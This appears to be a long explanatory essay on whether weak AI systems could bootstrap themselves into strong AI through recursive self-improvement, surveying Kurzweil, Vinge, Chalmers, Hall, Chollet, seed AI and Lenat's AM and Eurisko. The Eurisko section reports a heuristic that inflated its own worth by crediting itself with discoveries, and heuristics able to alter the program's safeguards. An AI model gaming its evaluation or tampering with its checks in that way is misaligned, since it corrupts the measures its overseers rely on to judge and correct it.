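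Roodman has a more practical reason for not expecting infinite output. In his equations, an invention improves the entire world economy at once, but real inventions take time to spread. With these delays, he thinks output could become "stupendously big" but not infinite. When he also included natural resources that growth uses up, output in the model soared and then collapsed. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, but they too interpret it as a change to a different kind of behaviour.

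The objection is a good reason to distrust the dates. If the infinities are artefacts of the fitted curves, then 2026, 2030, 2047 and 2052 give no reason to expect strong AI by those years. A good fit to past data also cannot show that growth will continue, because growth that is about to level off can look much the same as growth that is not. But strong AI needs only a finite amount of progress, so growth could produce it and then slow down.

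### Kurzweil's order of events

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argued that the cost of computing falls exponentially, and that progress, while remaining finite, will only seem to break with the past because people cannot keep up with it. He expected that by around 2020 a thousand dollars would buy about as much computing power as a human brain has, and that by 2029 a machine would match human intelligence. He put the singularity in 2045, when he thought machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humanity.

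Strong AI therefore arrives sixteen years before the singularity. In Kurzweil's account, the accelerating growth that leads up to 2045 builds it. Whether the singularity can build strong AI then depends on whether "singularity" means that growth or the event of 2045.

Kurzweil knew that a powerful enough computer would not be intelligent without the right software. He expected neuroscientists to find much of what was missing by scanning the brain in ever finer detail, so that programmers could copy its methods. His forecast therefore depends on progress in understanding the brain as well as on cheaper computing, which does not guarantee that progress.

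### Making people smarter first

Vinge gave a more direct reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion has to start with strong AI. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build a superhumanly intelligent computer.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
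- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Good's reasoning works as well for people as for machines. If people with better links to their computers are better designers than anyone before them, they can design still better links, and eventually perhaps a strong AI. In that case an intelligence explosion would have led to the first strong AI, and the first premise of the argument from timing would be false.

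Vinge thought that improving people might be easier than building a mind from nothing, since the human brain already solves the hardest design problems. But the biological route would be slow if it meant waiting for more intelligent children to grow up, because each generation would need about twenty years to become researchers. Networks and interfaces can improve much faster, but they may not help with the part of the work that holds people back. Someone who can look up any fact instantly may still be unable to think of a new kind of AI.

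### Engelbart's tools for making tools

The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came close to trying this. In 1962 he proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools, and he led a team that worked on the idea for many years. In 1968 he demonstrated the results to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse the public had seen. He also had a Bootstrap Institute to pursue the idea.

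In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of blog posts, the economist Robin Hanson compares Engelbart's team with UberTool, an imaginary company that uses its tools to improve one another and keeps the best ones to itself until it can dominate most industries. Hanson says that sets of tools do sometimes improve each other rapidly for a while, but that at most three such "storms" in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

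Engelbart seemed well placed to start another. He understood long before most people what computer tools would look like, and he had a skilled team. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Their tools do not seem to have made them exceptionally productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

Hanson thinks this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A few more brilliant ideas would not have helped Engelbart much. Even a visit to the future to see modern software would probably have made little difference.

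Yudkowsky puts more weight on "recursivity", which is how quickly a system's output becomes a means of producing more, or changes the system itself. He thinks that recursivity and the degree to which early gains make later ones easier largely explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. He titled his post on the case "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". A better mouse helps a programmer edit a document, but the same brain still has to decide what to write. If editing is a tenth of the work of designing a new tool, even instant editing would leave nine-tenths of the work.

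If Hanson is right, a single self-improving program would also lack the thousands of small insights that a community supplies. If Yudkowsky is right, a program that improved its own thinking might get past the point where Engelbart's team stopped. We cannot tell from this case which explanation is right, because both fit it. The team also lost its funding, so nobody knows what it would have achieved with another twenty years.

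Science as a whole has been better at improving itself than any one team. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall describes the scientific community as a self-improving system. Its discoveries lead to better instruments, communication and modelling tools, which help many other scientists make discoveries. Individual scientists need not become more intelligent, because the improvement is in the knowledge they share. If that shared knowledge counts as the "self" in self-improvement, the process began centuries ago without AI.

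### Computing power, money and a working design

Growth can supply much of what people need to build a strong AI, but they would still have to work out how to build it. Cheaper computing lets them run experiments that used to cost too much, and a richer economy can pay for more experiments and more researchers to think of them.

In Kremer's and Roodman's models, more inventors or more money automatically produce better technology. But the models describe the average of all inventions and cannot predict any particular one, so an economy can become much richer without producing a specific machine that people hoped for. Roodman gives the example of aviation, which advanced much less in the half-century after the first Moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747 than in the half-century before. World output kept rising meanwhile, and doubled between 2000 and 2019 alone.

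Computing power can make up for a clumsy design, but only to some extent. Hall mentions a mathematical model of a machine that could learn anything we would intuitively regard as learnable, so in a sense a design for a very general learner already exists. But running it would take far too much computing to be practical, even after any realistic fall in costs. Researchers need a design that works on computers they can afford. As prices fall, more designs meet that condition, but somebody still has to find one or write a program that can find one.

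## How capable the starting system must be

Proposals for how capable a program must be to improve itself into strong AI vary widely. Turing thought a machine with a child's mind might be enough. Hall thinks unlimited self-improvement would require a community of machines, each as capable as a research scientist.

Turing's and Hall's proposals do not contradict each other, because Turing wanted only an adult mind, while Hall was asking about growth that never stops. People also mean different things by a "weak" starting system. It may have few abilities at first but a design that was very hard to find.

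### A child's mind

Turing proposed starting with a child machine because writing an adult mind would take too long. In a 1950 passage that Hall quotes, Turing says he produces about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That is about a billion digits and 3,000 years of labour. Hall estimates that teaching a child machine would take some of one adult's time for twenty years, which is less than 1% of that labour.

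Starting with a child's mind saves work only if that mind is easy to program. Turing hoped it was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Hall adds that adults keep learning and forming new concepts, so anyone who programs an adult mind must program those abilities too. If programmers can do that, they might as well do it first and let the machine learn the rest.

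Human children become adults, so a machine that learned as they do should become strong AI. But its first abilities are a poor guide to how hard it would be to build. A three-year-old cannot do algebra, yet she learns a language from the people around her. If most of the difficulty of strong AI lies in that kind of learning, a child machine would take less code than an adult one but almost as much thought. Turing's plan would fail if the child machine needed nearly as much mechanism as the adult. In 2007 Hall thought the field had done the reverse, and had come close to building a mind with everything except the ability to learn and grow.

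The child machine does not have to understand or change its own program. It would be a way to reach strong AI from a less capable starting system, with human teachers doing much of the work, and would not require an intelligence explosion.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI", which an entry on LessWrong defines as an AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. According to the entry, a seed AI would probably begin with minimal intelligence and reach or pass human level after many rounds of rewriting.

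*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) compares programmers with evolution to explain why such a low start might be possible. Suppose an eye needs five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each is present in a fifth of the population independently of the others. Only one individual in 3,125 will have a complete eye. A gene that helps only in a complete eye will therefore rarely help, and it won't spread until the other four are common. Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it had to accumulate many complicated parts, each useful for some other reason, before it produced general intelligence.

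Programmers can plan all the parts together and begin with a crude version of each. The result might be what Yudkowsky calls a "complete but imbecilic mind". As soon as it has any intelligence, that intelligence is a tool for building the next version.

He warns that a primitive mind is not necessarily simple. Even a feeble mind of this kind would need the right set of parts working together, and finding that set could be most of the problem. The argument also doesn't establish how useful such a mind would be as a tool. It might save its programmers only a few hours a year. If people built complete but feeble minds and their attempts to improve themselves failed without a programmer's help, there would be no case for starting with such a weak system.

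Yudkowsky has also described a much more capable seed. In a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, the AI researcher François Chollet described a seed AI as having problem-solving abilities "slightly surpassing that of humans". Yudkowsky agreed in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) that this was more or less what he had meant when he coined the term in 1998. A seed that capable is already beyond strong AI, so it cannot be a means of building it.

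### Programs that contain their own description

A program that rewrites itself needs some access to its own design. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied the related problem of how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things sometimes have more complex descendants. He thought that machines below a "critical size" would build only simpler things, while machines above it could build things as complex as themselves or more so.

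Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has one part that builds whatever a tape describes, one that copies tapes, and a controller. The tape describes all three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, has the builder make a new machine from one copy, and attaches the other copy to the new machine. Because the copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, the tape does not have to describe itself, which would require an endless series of descriptions of descriptions.

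Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a preprint from July 2026, propose a similar threshold for self-improving AI. By "introspection" they mean a program's ability to simulate its own running, which has nothing to do with consciousness. Their self-improving program repeats three steps:

1. It simulates its own code for a limited number of steps.
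2. It evaluates what happened in the simulation.
3. It writes a modified program, which then runs in its place.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that such programs exist. For any procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes, there is some program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. If f is the procedure "simulate, evaluate and modify", then e carries out this procedure on its own code.

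Zhang and colleagues prove three main results about self-modification:

- Starting from a program of this kind, some finite series of modifications leads to any program whatever. Every program along the way, except perhaps the last, can still modify itself.
- A program that can make any chosen change to any part of itself must contain a description of its whole working part, together with machinery for reading that description.
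- If some programs meet a given standard of performance and others don't, no procedure can tell correctly in every case which do.

The first result shows that the design can reach a strong AI's program, if one exists, but it does not give a practical way of getting there. The proof uses a program that accepts every change and tries all possible texts in order of length until it finds the right one. There are about 2 × 10^90 texts of just 300 binary digits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

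The second result assumes that the program works out its changes itself and that nobody gives it its own source code. To change only one part of itself, the program must be able to reproduce the rest exactly, so it needs complete information about itself. It cannot contain a literal copy of itself as one of its parts, because that part would have to be as long as the whole program. It must instead store a description of itself and expand it when needed, much as von Neumann's machine does.

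These assumptions are reasonable for a program that must work entirely on its own, but a laboratory has no reason to follow them. An ordinary program can open the file containing its source code. Zhang and colleagues accept that such a program needs no inner description, but reply that it is then not fully autonomous. That matters little to engineers who only want to build a strong AI. The assumptions also exclude random mutation, although evolution produced human intelligence through mutations that no organism designed.

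According to the third result, a self-improving program must sometimes evaluate its successors incorrectly or reach no conclusion about them. It can use limited tests, as the commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Eurisko suggested, but no amount of intelligence would make those tests correct for every possible program.

The threshold is a conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively, without human help, only if it begins with this introspective design. Zhang and colleagues say that meeting the condition does not guarantee better performance. Evidence against the conjecture would be a self-contained program that kept getting better at improving itself even though it could describe and change only part of its code.

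Whether a system is above the threshold for self-improvement depends very little on its intelligence. The program in the first proof only counts through possible texts, yet it is above the threshold, while a person may well be below it. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that today's large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, have crossed it. One reason is that such a model has no established way to read or control its own weights, the numbers that determine what it does.

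### When the system does most of the work

*Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines his "crossover" as the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by people's work on it. The idea is that a better system then contributes more to its own improvement, and people can no longer hold the process back by working slowly.

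The crossover, the level of ability at which a system contributes as much to its own improvement as its makers do, depends on how much the makers contribute. Suppose, for example, that the makers add 10 points a year to the system's ability and the system adds 5% of its current ability. At 100 points the system contributes 5 points a year, and at 200 it reaches the crossover by contributing 10. If the makers hire more people and add 20 points a year, the crossover rises to 400, even though the system now improves faster at every level of ability. If the makers stop work, even a very weak system is past the crossover, because nobody else is contributing.

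Crossing the threshold need not start an explosion either. With the original staff, the system grows by 15% a year at 100 points, 10% at 200 and 7.5% at 400, and the rate keeps falling towards 5% even as the system does more of the work. The growth rate would rise only if the system's own contribution grew faster than its ability.

Bostrom expects a promising project to attract interest and grow until it can drive most of its own improvement. *Superintelligence 6* objects that he gives no quantitative estimate of where that point lies, and that projects often attract more effort without rivaling the rest of the world as a source of useful ideas. Hanson likewise doubts that one project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world. A project that buys its chips and reads outside research still relies on other people's work.

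The crossover could therefore come before or after strong AI. A program that could not run a household might still do most of the work of improving itself. A strong AI that did the work of one person in a laboratory of a thousand would be far from the crossover, unless the laboratory could afford to run many copies of it.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers starts his main argument at human level. It has three premises, each of which assumes that people and machines use the abilities they have:

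1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as people.
2. Soon afterwards there will be AI+, more intelligent than any person.
3. Soon after that there will be AI++, far more intelligent still.

His support for the first premise does not rely on self-improvement. He argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. An opponent could reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

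The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers requires an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but improving the process does not produce more intelligent babies. Simulating a brain has a similar drawback, since a more accurate simulation just copies the same mind more faithfully. It might still help, because people could speed up the copy or learn from it how the brain works. Chalmers thinks that direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution would probably all be extendible. The premise could fail if human intelligence were close to the highest possible, or if people could create intelligence only up to their own level, but he sees little reason to expect either.

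His third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which Thorstad disputes. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. If the gains start at 10% but halve with each generation, the total increase never reaches 22%. The thesis only has to hold until the machines reach AI++.

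Chalmers offers Turing as evidence that small differences in intelligence can matter a great deal. Turing differed little from an average person on any scale that includes mice, but he could design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is one carefully chosen comparison, and Turing had other mathematicians' work to build on. It gives some support to Chalmers's claim, but it isn't a reason to think that small differences will continue to matter this much for 49 generations.

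#### Starting below human level

Chalmers remarks that the path "need not start at the human level". He also restates his argument without assuming a single thing called intelligence, and this version shows what a weaker starting system would need. If the chosen ability is programming, for example, G(x) is the programming ability of a system x, and G′(x) is the programming ability of the best system that x can create. The starting system must be able to create a better programmer than itself, which means G′(x) > G(x). Every increase in G must then bring at least a proportionate increase in G′.

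Suppose that people have a programming ability of 100, and that a program with an ability of 10 can create one with an ability of 11. If each new program can also create one at least 10 percent more able than itself, the next has an ability of at least 12.1, and the series passes 100 within 25 generations. These figures are invented, but they show that the starting program can be less able than its makers in general, as long as it can create a program better than itself.

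The first step in self-improvement is harder than it sounds, because the program must find something its makers missed. rwallace thought self-improvement would fail at this step. Chalmers admits it is not obvious that any system below human level can create one more capable than itself. He thinks people are the clearest example of a system that can, because he expects them to create AI+.

Chalmers mentions one theoretical design for self-improvement below human level, the Gödel machine of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will serve its goals better than continuing to look for another change. Zhang and colleagues show that their introspective program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine if it searches for such proofs and accepts only the changes they support. But nobody had built a Gödel machine when Chalmers wrote in 2010,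 and he saw large practical obstacles to using one to reach strong AI.

### Hall's universal learner

Hall asks whether there is a level of ability at which a learning machine can improve itself without limit. He calls this "universality", by analogy with the universal Turing machine. A fairly simple computer can run any program given enough time and memory, so perhaps a fairly simple mind could learn anything.

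He treats this question separately from speed. He expected that, at the rate computers were improving, the same software would run a thousand times as fast for the same money ten years after the first human-level AI. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime output in a couple of weeks, but it still couldn't learn anything that the slow version couldn't.

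#### Reasons to think there is no such level

Hall's first argument against universality is based on animals. Cats house-train their kittens and chimpanzees learn many skills, but every species has a limit to what it can learn. People may have one too. They do much of their learning, including language, in definite phases of childhood, then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No individual person improves exponentially, so anyone who thinks a machine could do so should explain how.

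Experience in AI was also discouraging. Self-improvement was one of seven topics in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which established AI as a field. In 1958 John McCarthy, one of the organisers, proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which inspired much useful research but never learned in the general way he intended. Later programs either learned only within an area their programmers had fixed or had general abilities that their programmers had to extend by hand. The programs of Douglas Lenat, Eurisko's author, came closest to the goal, but they too eventually stopped improving. Hall concedes that such failures cannot rule out every possible learning machine.

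His last counterargument concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations to others before it has seen any evidence. Every learner needs such a bias. A program that assumes all relationships are straight lines can learn a line from two points, but it will never learn a curve. A stronger bias speeds up learning but limits what can be learned, so any learner fast enough to be useful may be too narrow to be universal.

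#### Reasons to think there is

On the other side, Hall points to Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which can find any regularity in any series of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but programs can approximate it, and there seems to be no point at which the approximations must stop improving. Hall calls this only suggestive, and the better approximations might never be fast enough to use.

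He also draws an analogy with reproduction. Living cells copy themselves all the time, but someone who knew only factories might think this impossible, because no factory can make a complete copy of itself. Perhaps a mind could build new concepts for itself in a similarly open-ended way. As he argued, evolution has already kept a search going long after one would have expected it to stall.

Hall recognizes that many people may be wrong to feel that they could learn anything with enough time, because people do not notice what they are unable to notice, and many get stuck in mathematics or economics. But people can work around some of their limits. Mathematicians learn to work with four-dimensional objects, for example, even though nobody can picture one.

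Hall's more striking argument comes from human history. People and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, but there are only about 100,000 chimpanzees, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains 10% larger than ours, but their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years. By the dates Hall uses, they disappeared within 6,000 years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. He infers that our ancestors crossed some mental threshold, and that an unlimited ability to learn would explain the difference. A large but limited ability would explain it too. Hall also admits that some of his information about Neanderthals was already out of date.

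Hall finds the scientific community the most convincing example of universality. Scientists forget things, grow old and die, but the community keeps their discoveries and has repeatedly replaced its most basic ideas. People worked out that the earth moves round the sun, even though their instincts tell them that the ground stands still. If people can build one human-level machine, they can build many and organise them as a scientific community. Hall concludes that universality is possible and that we already have at least one example of it.

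The success of science does not show that a mind can keep redesigning itself, because science has improved people's knowledge and instruments much more than their brains. Nobody has found an upper limit to what people can learn through science, but a few centuries may be too short a time to reach one.

#### Why Hall wants a community

Hall suspects that the average human mind falls just short of universality, and suggests that our ancestors did not need everyone to be an inventor. He estimates that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and notes that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. These figures are rough, since well under 1% of people have an IQ that high, but they lead him to ask whether an AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done when it ran faster, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would take off.

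Hall doubts that even one very able researcher would be enough. A single mind can get stuck in its habits, however long it lives. Important discoveries often come from people who disagree with their whole field, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed that the continents move. A community contains people with different biases, and one person's bias may suit a problem that the others can't solve. Hall gives the same answer to the argument from inductive bias.

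He therefore concludes that self-improvement cannot sustain itself without limit until there is a community of AIs as capable as research scientists. He expected this to take time, partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would work as secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That guess now looks wrong, since Zhang and colleagues describe several current systems that rewrite parts of their own software, although none is close to human level in everything. The rest of his conclusion would be wrong if a single machine kept improving indefinitely without a community to correct its habits.

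### Civilisation as the inventor

Chollet, who created the machine-learning tool Keras, thinks that even a superhuman AI could not create a better one alone, just as no individual human could create a superhuman AI. In his 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argues that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and other people. Children who grow up without human company do not develop human intelligence, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had few opportunities to use her talent. He writes that "It is civilization as a whole that will create superhuman AI", with contributions from billions of people over thousands of years.

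In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says that this requires a rule that no single agent can get much further with a problem than civilisation has. He thinks Go refutes any such rule. Players had accumulated knowledge of the game for centuries, and no person could have rediscovered it alone. The program AlphaGo Zero started without any of this knowledge and surpassed them after three days of playing itself. He also mentions a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people coordinating their moves online. People are evidently not very good at thinking together, perhaps because speech is so slow.

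The examples refute a completely general rule, but AI research lacks the feedback that Go provides. A Go program can play a vast number of games and find out at once who won each, while nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to score a new design for a mind. Yudkowsky answers that Go programs and people differ only in how general their problems are, and that nobody has shown why self-teaching should work for one and not the other, but nobody has shown that it will work for both either. People also designed AlphaGo Zero, so its success is evidence of what a finished system can do, not of what a weak program can turn itself into.

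They also disagree about how much faster thinking would speed up progress, and none of their estimates is based on measurements. Chollet writes that human brains were never "a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to wait for their computers, and guesses that progress might become fifty times faster. *Superintelligence 6* reports the writer Kevin Kelly's view that slower processes would soon hold up faster thinking, so the gain would be much smaller.

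Chollet rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he is much less hostile to bootstrapping than his title suggests. He believes that civilisation already improves itself through its tools, that it will use AI to help design later AI, and that this may eventually lead to something more intelligent than a person. A lone machine fails his test however clever it is, but a weak program can still be useful as one of civilisation's tools.

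### Room below strong AI

A system can bootstrap to strong AI only if it starts below that level. The table lists the proposals roughly in order of how much intelligence they require at the start, from lowest to highest.

| Starting system | What it must do | Is it below strong AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Introspective program (Zhang and colleagues) | Describe, simulate and change its own code | It can be, with almost no intelligence |
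| Seed AI, as LessWrong defines it | Rewrite its own code, starting from minimal intelligence | Yes |
| Child machine (Turing) | Learn from teachers as a child does | Yes, until it grows up |
| Self-amplifying program (Chalmers) | Create a system better than itself, with proportionate gains afterwards | It can be |
| System at the crossover (Bostrom) | Contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does | It depends on how much others contribute |
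| Human-level AI (Chalmers) | Match people, as the product of an extendible method | No |
| Seed AI, as Yudkowsky described it in 2017 | Design better AI, with abilities slightly above human | No |
| Research community (Hall) | Work together as scientists do | No |
| Civilisation (Chollet) | Combine the work of people and their tools | No single machine is enough |

Loosemore and Goertzel's AGI must understand its own design, so it belongs with the human-level systems. Walsh's objection applies to every starting system, because people still have to be clever enough to build it.

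Hall's place near the bottom of the table does not rule out bootstrapping, because his threshold is for unlimited improvement. A program that started well below human level could build a strong AI even if it stalled just above human level and never became universal in his sense. It would need to satisfy Chalmers's condition only until it reached human level. Up to that point, it would have to create something better than itself at each stage, and the gains would have to continue.

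## Why early self-improving programs stopped improving

The best-known early attempts at self-improvement stalled after initial gains. Lenat's 1976 program AM seemed to do original mathematics, then stopped producing new ideas. He designed its successor, Eurisko, to improve its own methods, but it never became capable of general scientific discovery either. These failures are unusually informative because Lenat spent years working out what had gone wrong, while AI researchers at the time usually dropped a project after a few impressive examples.

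### AM and its short definitions

AM started with some simple concepts about sets and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to define a new concept whenever some, but not all, examples of one concept were also examples of another. The program worked in a loop:

1. It took the most promising task from a list, such as finding examples of a concept.
2. It ran the heuristics that were relevant to the task. Some of them made new concepts by changing or combining old ones.
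3. Other heuristics scored the new concepts for usefulness and interest.
4. The best of them suggested further tasks for the list.

AM reached prime numbers this way. It found that some numbers have exactly two divisors, as 7 has only 1 and 7, and it made a concept of these numbers. It then tried adding primes and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

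Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), came to think that Lisp had been a lucky choice of programming language for AM. AM stored each concept as a small Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checked that a thing was a set and that all its elements were sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for a list of lists, also a sensible concept, and AM could do this without any representation of what either word meant. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas can be written in a line or two of it, and a small change to one often produces another.

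AM built its new concepts out of earlier ones, so their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Its methods of changing them stayed the same, and fewer and fewer of the changes were any good, because a small change is more likely to ruin a long definition than a short one. The same is true of English words. Changing one letter of "cat" can give "bat", "cot" or "car", but changing one letter of "mathematics" will almost certainly give nonsense.

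Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs at MIT, found another cause. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) examines the heuristic that produced AM's numbers. The heuristic replaced every element of a list with the same symbol, T, so any list of three things became T, T, T. Lists of the same length were now identical, and each could stand for a number, but Lenat, not AM, recognised them as numbers and named them. The heuristic worked with only a few ways of grouping lists, and a row of identical Ts left nothing more to group, so AM used it only once.

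Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep making discoveries only if it can build further concepts from its new ones. His explanation is compatible with Lenat's, since a program can lose some of its methods abruptly while the others gradually become less productive. Neither measured how much each cause contributed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up experiments that would explain its successes and failures.

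### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat first blamed AM's heuristics. Rules that worked well for sets were less helpful once AM moved on to numbers, and it could not invent better ones. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics the way it explored sets and numbers. Lenat and John Seely Brown admit in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983) that this turned out to be much harder than it had seemed.

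Each heuristic consisted of a condition and an action, and either could be more than a page of Lisp. When the program altered code this long, the results were nearly always useless, for the same reason that AM's longest definitions had been hard to improve. Lenat spent several years breaking the heuristics into smaller parts, each with its own label. One part might define when a rule was worth considering, and another what it should print at the end. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce good heuristics again. Lenat and Brown therefore gave much more weight to the way a program represents its knowledge.

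Eurisko chose a topic, such as games or number theory, then a task within it, and then the heuristics that applied. It gave each concept a worth from 0 to 1,000 and adjusted the number as results came in. In one war game, the worth of energy guns fell from an initial 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that heavy armour made ships immune to them. Heuristics had a worth too. Eurisko stored them in the same format as everything else, so one heuristic could rewrite another.

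For example, one of Eurisko's rules was to try generalising anything that had often been successful. Eurisko applied this rule to a successful heuristic that was worth considering only when several conditions all held, and replaced the "and" between the conditions with "or". The new version was considered much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one, which became permanent, against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's condition.

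This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because Eurisko had become slightly better at improving its heuristics. But Lenat estimated that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much work as testing an ordinary concept, since the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to judge the heuristic. By the same reasoning, testing a heuristic for making heuristics might require testing a dozen heuristics, and so about 144 concepts. The work could grow faster than the benefits even if every level worked.

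Eurisko's heuristics could also score well without improving the program. One quickly reached a worth of 999, which excited Lenat until he found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Because the heuristics could alter any safeguard in the code they had access to, he had to put a small part of the program beyond their reach. Another heuristic rated all machine-written heuristics as terrible and directed Eurisko to delete them, but it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

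Lenat had hoped that Eurisko would also improve its main control program. It could change this code, but the changes always produced bugs. Eurisko therefore mostly improved its heuristics, and the loop that chose and ran them was still the one Lenat had written.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships and then fight one another. The rules filled about 200 pages. Each ship had about 50 features, with roughly ten options for each, so a single ship had something like 10^50 possible designs, far too many to try them all.

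Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave Eurisko a respectable fleet of twenty large ships to start from. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated battles between the old and new versions, and tried to derive a general rule from the difference between winner and loser. The changes were random at first, but once Eurisko found that more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour all helped, it used these findings to choose the next changes. It also found that the best value for a feature was usually near, but not at, an extreme.

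Eurisko entered the 1981 national tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Nearly all its opponents brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, Eurisko had 46 ships left against a single enemy ship after four exchanges of fire. It won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of its best designs illegal or useless, but it won again with fast ships that had no armour. Most of its general heuristics about the game still applied under the new rules.

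It is hard to say how much of this was Eurisko's own work. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and after every twelve hours or so Lenat went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. If he did this throughout, he intervened about a hundred times. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, but thought neither could have won alone. The journalist George Johnson gave the program more credit, writing that it had discovered its principles itself "with some help from its inventor". Lenat does say that all the innovative designs came from Eurisko, and that he mainly recognised good ideas it had undervalued and caught errors that would have wasted time. There was no run without him for comparison, so the percentages are only his impression.

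The victories are also weak evidence that Eurisko could design anything except Traveller fleets. In the game, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit still left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat admitted that most of its discoveries were loopholes of this kind.

Eurisko did less well in subjects that people already knew thoroughly. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting. It also produced 11 valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. It had more success with three-dimensional computer chips, then a very new field, where about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting.

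Lenat's 1983 paper describes Eurisko while it was still making discoveries, so the paper can't explain why the program stopped improving. But it shows how much Eurisko depended on people. They had to supply the starting concepts for every new field, and Lenat did much of the work of making the heuristics easier to change. Without this help, Eurisko would probably have stalled much as AM did, once its discoveries outgrew the language it used to describe them. Eurisko had begun to extend that language itself, adding about one new kind of label for every seven heuristics, but nobody knows how far this could have gone.

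### A compiler with nothing left to gain

Unlike Eurisko, the optimising compiler that Chiang describes in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter* cannot write new rules. Its first pass over its own source code makes it faster and applies every optimisation it knows, so a second pass changes nothing.

The extra speed would help more if the compiler searched for improvements under a time limit. With an hour to search, a compiler that had doubled its speed could check twice as many possibilities and might find an improvement it had missed. That could make it faster still and extend its next search. How long this continues depends on how quickly the remaining improvements become harder to find.

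AM had this difficulty too. More computing time would have let it try more changes to its half-page definitions, but a growing share of those changes were worthless. Faster computers can make up for a falling success rate only while their speed grows faster than the success rate falls.

### Does every such program have to stop?

AM, Eurisko and Chiang's compiler have different weaknesses, some of which can be repaired. Lenat raised the success rate by storing heuristics in smaller pieces. Haase built his program Cyrano so that its new concepts could always go back into the process that made them, although as of 1987 it had not yet made the further discoveries he expected. Yampolskiy reports that critics instead blame the lack of lasting self-improvement on the bootstrap fallacy, the belief in improvement without limit.

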